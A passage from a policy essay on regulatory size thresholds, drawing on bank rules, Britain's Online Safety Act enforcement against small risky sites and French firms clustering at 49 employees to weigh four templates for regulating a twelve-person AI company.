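Regulators have continued to revise bank thresholds. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names American Express and the American arm of Deutsche Bank among the main beneficiaries of a proposed update. Bowman plans to adjust some limits every five years for inflation and economic growth. That makes sense for a threshold in dollars, which lose value over time, but not for a FLOP threshold meant to catch models with dangerous abilities.

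### Small websites with serious risks

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires websites and apps of any size that host users' posts to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Services in a top category have further duties. Parliament allowed ministers to define this category by a service's features alone, which could have brought in small but dangerous sites. However, the regulations of 2025 require at least 7 million British users, or 34 million for services that do not let users share other people's posts.

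Ofcom, the regulator, has tried to make up for this in how it enforces the duties that apply to everyone. Its chief executive announced a taskforce for "small but risky" services in the *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State* (2024). Ofcom (2025) says these services typically have monthly users equal to 1% of the British population or less (about 700,000 people) and risky features or a culture that endorses harm. The taskforce has concentrated on protecting children from sites that mainly host harmful material, such as posts encouraging suicide or eating disorders.

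Ofcom treats small services that pose little risk more gently. Its *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* offers an online tool for checking whether the Act applies, and says the regulator will usually give a service the chance to fix a problem before taking formal action. Even so, the Hamster Forum, a discussion site for people with pet hamsters, announced in 2025 that it would close because of the Act.

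Most of the early fines fell on small providers. Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* lists fines in the tens of thousands of pounds against the message board 4chan, an image-hosting site and Itai Tech, which ran an undressing site. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million for failing to check users' ages properly. By the end of that year it had opened investigations into 92 services. These figures show that a regulator can pursue small operators, but they don't measure whether the sites became safer. Ofcom also has trouble enforcing the rules against operators abroad, and 4chan has challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court.

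According to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap*, Ofcom decides where to spend its time by considering how many people use a service, how serious the harm could be, how vulnerable the users are, whether problems keep happening, and how the service responds to them. The number of users is only one of these factors, so a very dangerous site can be a priority even if few people visit it.

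An AI regulator could do much the same with companies that sell access to models, starting with those that advertise an "uncensored" model. It could open an account with the twelve-person company and test the chatbot. Judging the answers would take more expertise than recognising a post that encourages suicide, and the approach would miss people who run a model privately.

### Staying just below the threshold

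A size threshold can also change how companies behave. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50.

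In their model, a firm compares its profit at 49 employees with its profit at the larger size it would prefer, minus the cost of the rules. Having a few employees more or fewer than the preferred size makes little difference to profit, so even cheap rules can keep a firm at 49. In one example, the rules add 1% to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage. The smallest firm that chooses to cross the threshold then has 60 employees. At the same wage, every firm that would otherwise have had between 50 and about 61 employees stays at 49.

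Garicano and colleagues used the actual distribution of firms to estimate that the French rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the larger figure comes from unemployment, because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost. Workers lose the most. Small firms gain, because they pay slightly lower wages and don't have to follow the rules.

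However, much of the clustering may come from firms under-reporting their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcounts that firms declared on tax returns with payroll records, which are much harder to falsify. The spike at 49 disappeared in the payroll data. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Works councils were also present or being set up in about 25% of firms that declared a headcount just below the threshold, compared with 60% of those that declared one just above it.

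If so, the rules limited the growth of fewer firms than Garicano and colleagues thought, and more firms simply avoided the rules. Askenazy and colleagues note that such studies generally rely on the numbers firms declare, so the same doubt may apply to a related study of over 150,000 French firms, which ITIF (2021) cites as evidence that the threshold discouraged innovation.

For AI, misreporting is a bigger worry with computation than with revenue, which tax authorities and auditors check. A developer could also stop training just short of 10^26 FLOP, and a company modifying a model could stop just short of a third of the computation used to train the original. The French estimates of the overall cost don't apply to AI, since they reflect a whole economy and only a few AI companies are near any threshold.

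A lower revenue threshold would affect more companies. Suppose an exemption ends at $5 million in revenue, the duties cost $300,000 a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. It would need another $1.5 million in sales to cover that cost, so a company that expected to reach $6 million would earn more by staying just under $5 million. If the duties cost only $18,000, it would need another $90,000. Clustering just below the threshold is therefore a much smaller problem if expensive duties depend on the hazard and only cheap ones depend on size.

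### Four templates for the twelve-person company

Four approaches from these fields could apply to a small AI company: relief from paperwork only, an exemption that ends if a hazard appears, a hazard threshold with public help, and full exemption. To compare them, suppose the full rules require the company to publish a yearly report ($14,000), run a screening test on each release ($2,000), and pay for a full evaluation of any release that may have gained a dangerous ability ($150,000). These are the illustrative prices used earlier. Without any relief, a company that releases two versions a year would pay $18,000 a year if it trained its model on insurance letters, and $318,000 if it trained the model on virology papers.

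| Template | Yearly cost to the company, insurance letters | Yearly cost to the company, virology papers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from paperwork only | $4,000 | $304,000 | Problems that outsiders would have noticed in the report |
| Exemption lost on a hazard trigger | Nothing | $318,000 | Safeguards weakened by accident |
| Hazard threshold with public help | $18,000 | $18,000, plus $300,000 from public funds | Abilities that the testers fail to find |
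| Full exemption | Nothing | Nothing | Every danger the rules were meant to find |

Relief from paperwork follows the example of the GDPR, and the EU's AI Act already simplifies some documents for smaller firms. This relief leaves the safety work in place, so a company with a risky product is spared only the cheapest part of the burden. The virology company would save less than 5% of its costs and still spend a tenth of its revenue on tests. For the insurance company, the relief would remove most of the cost while reducing protection very little.

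An exemption could end when a hazard appears, as it does under the rules for small farms and weakened germs. The trigger could be training on dangerous material, knowingly removing refusals, or a regulator's finding that the product is unsafe. A company that removed the refusals from a base model that was dangerous without them would lose the exemption. The insurance company would pay nothing, but if training had weakened its model's safeguards, neither the company nor the regulator would be likely to notice. Requiring even exempt companies to run the screening test would mostly fix this, at a cost of $4,000 a year.

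The third template combines a threshold like Seveso's with help for firms that can't afford to comply. American workplace-safety regulators fund free, confidential advice for small businesses. The advisers don't issue fines, but a business that uses the service must correct any serious hazards they find. An AI regulator could similarly test popular base models, supply the screening test, and pay for full evaluations of small companies' models. The virology company would then pay about 0.6% of its revenue instead of more than 10%, and taxpayers or the industry would pay the rest.

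The American produce rules fully exempt the smallest farms, those that sell no more than $25,000 of produce a year. Such a farm grows too little food to poison many people. The twelve-person company's size doesn't limit how many people its model could harm.
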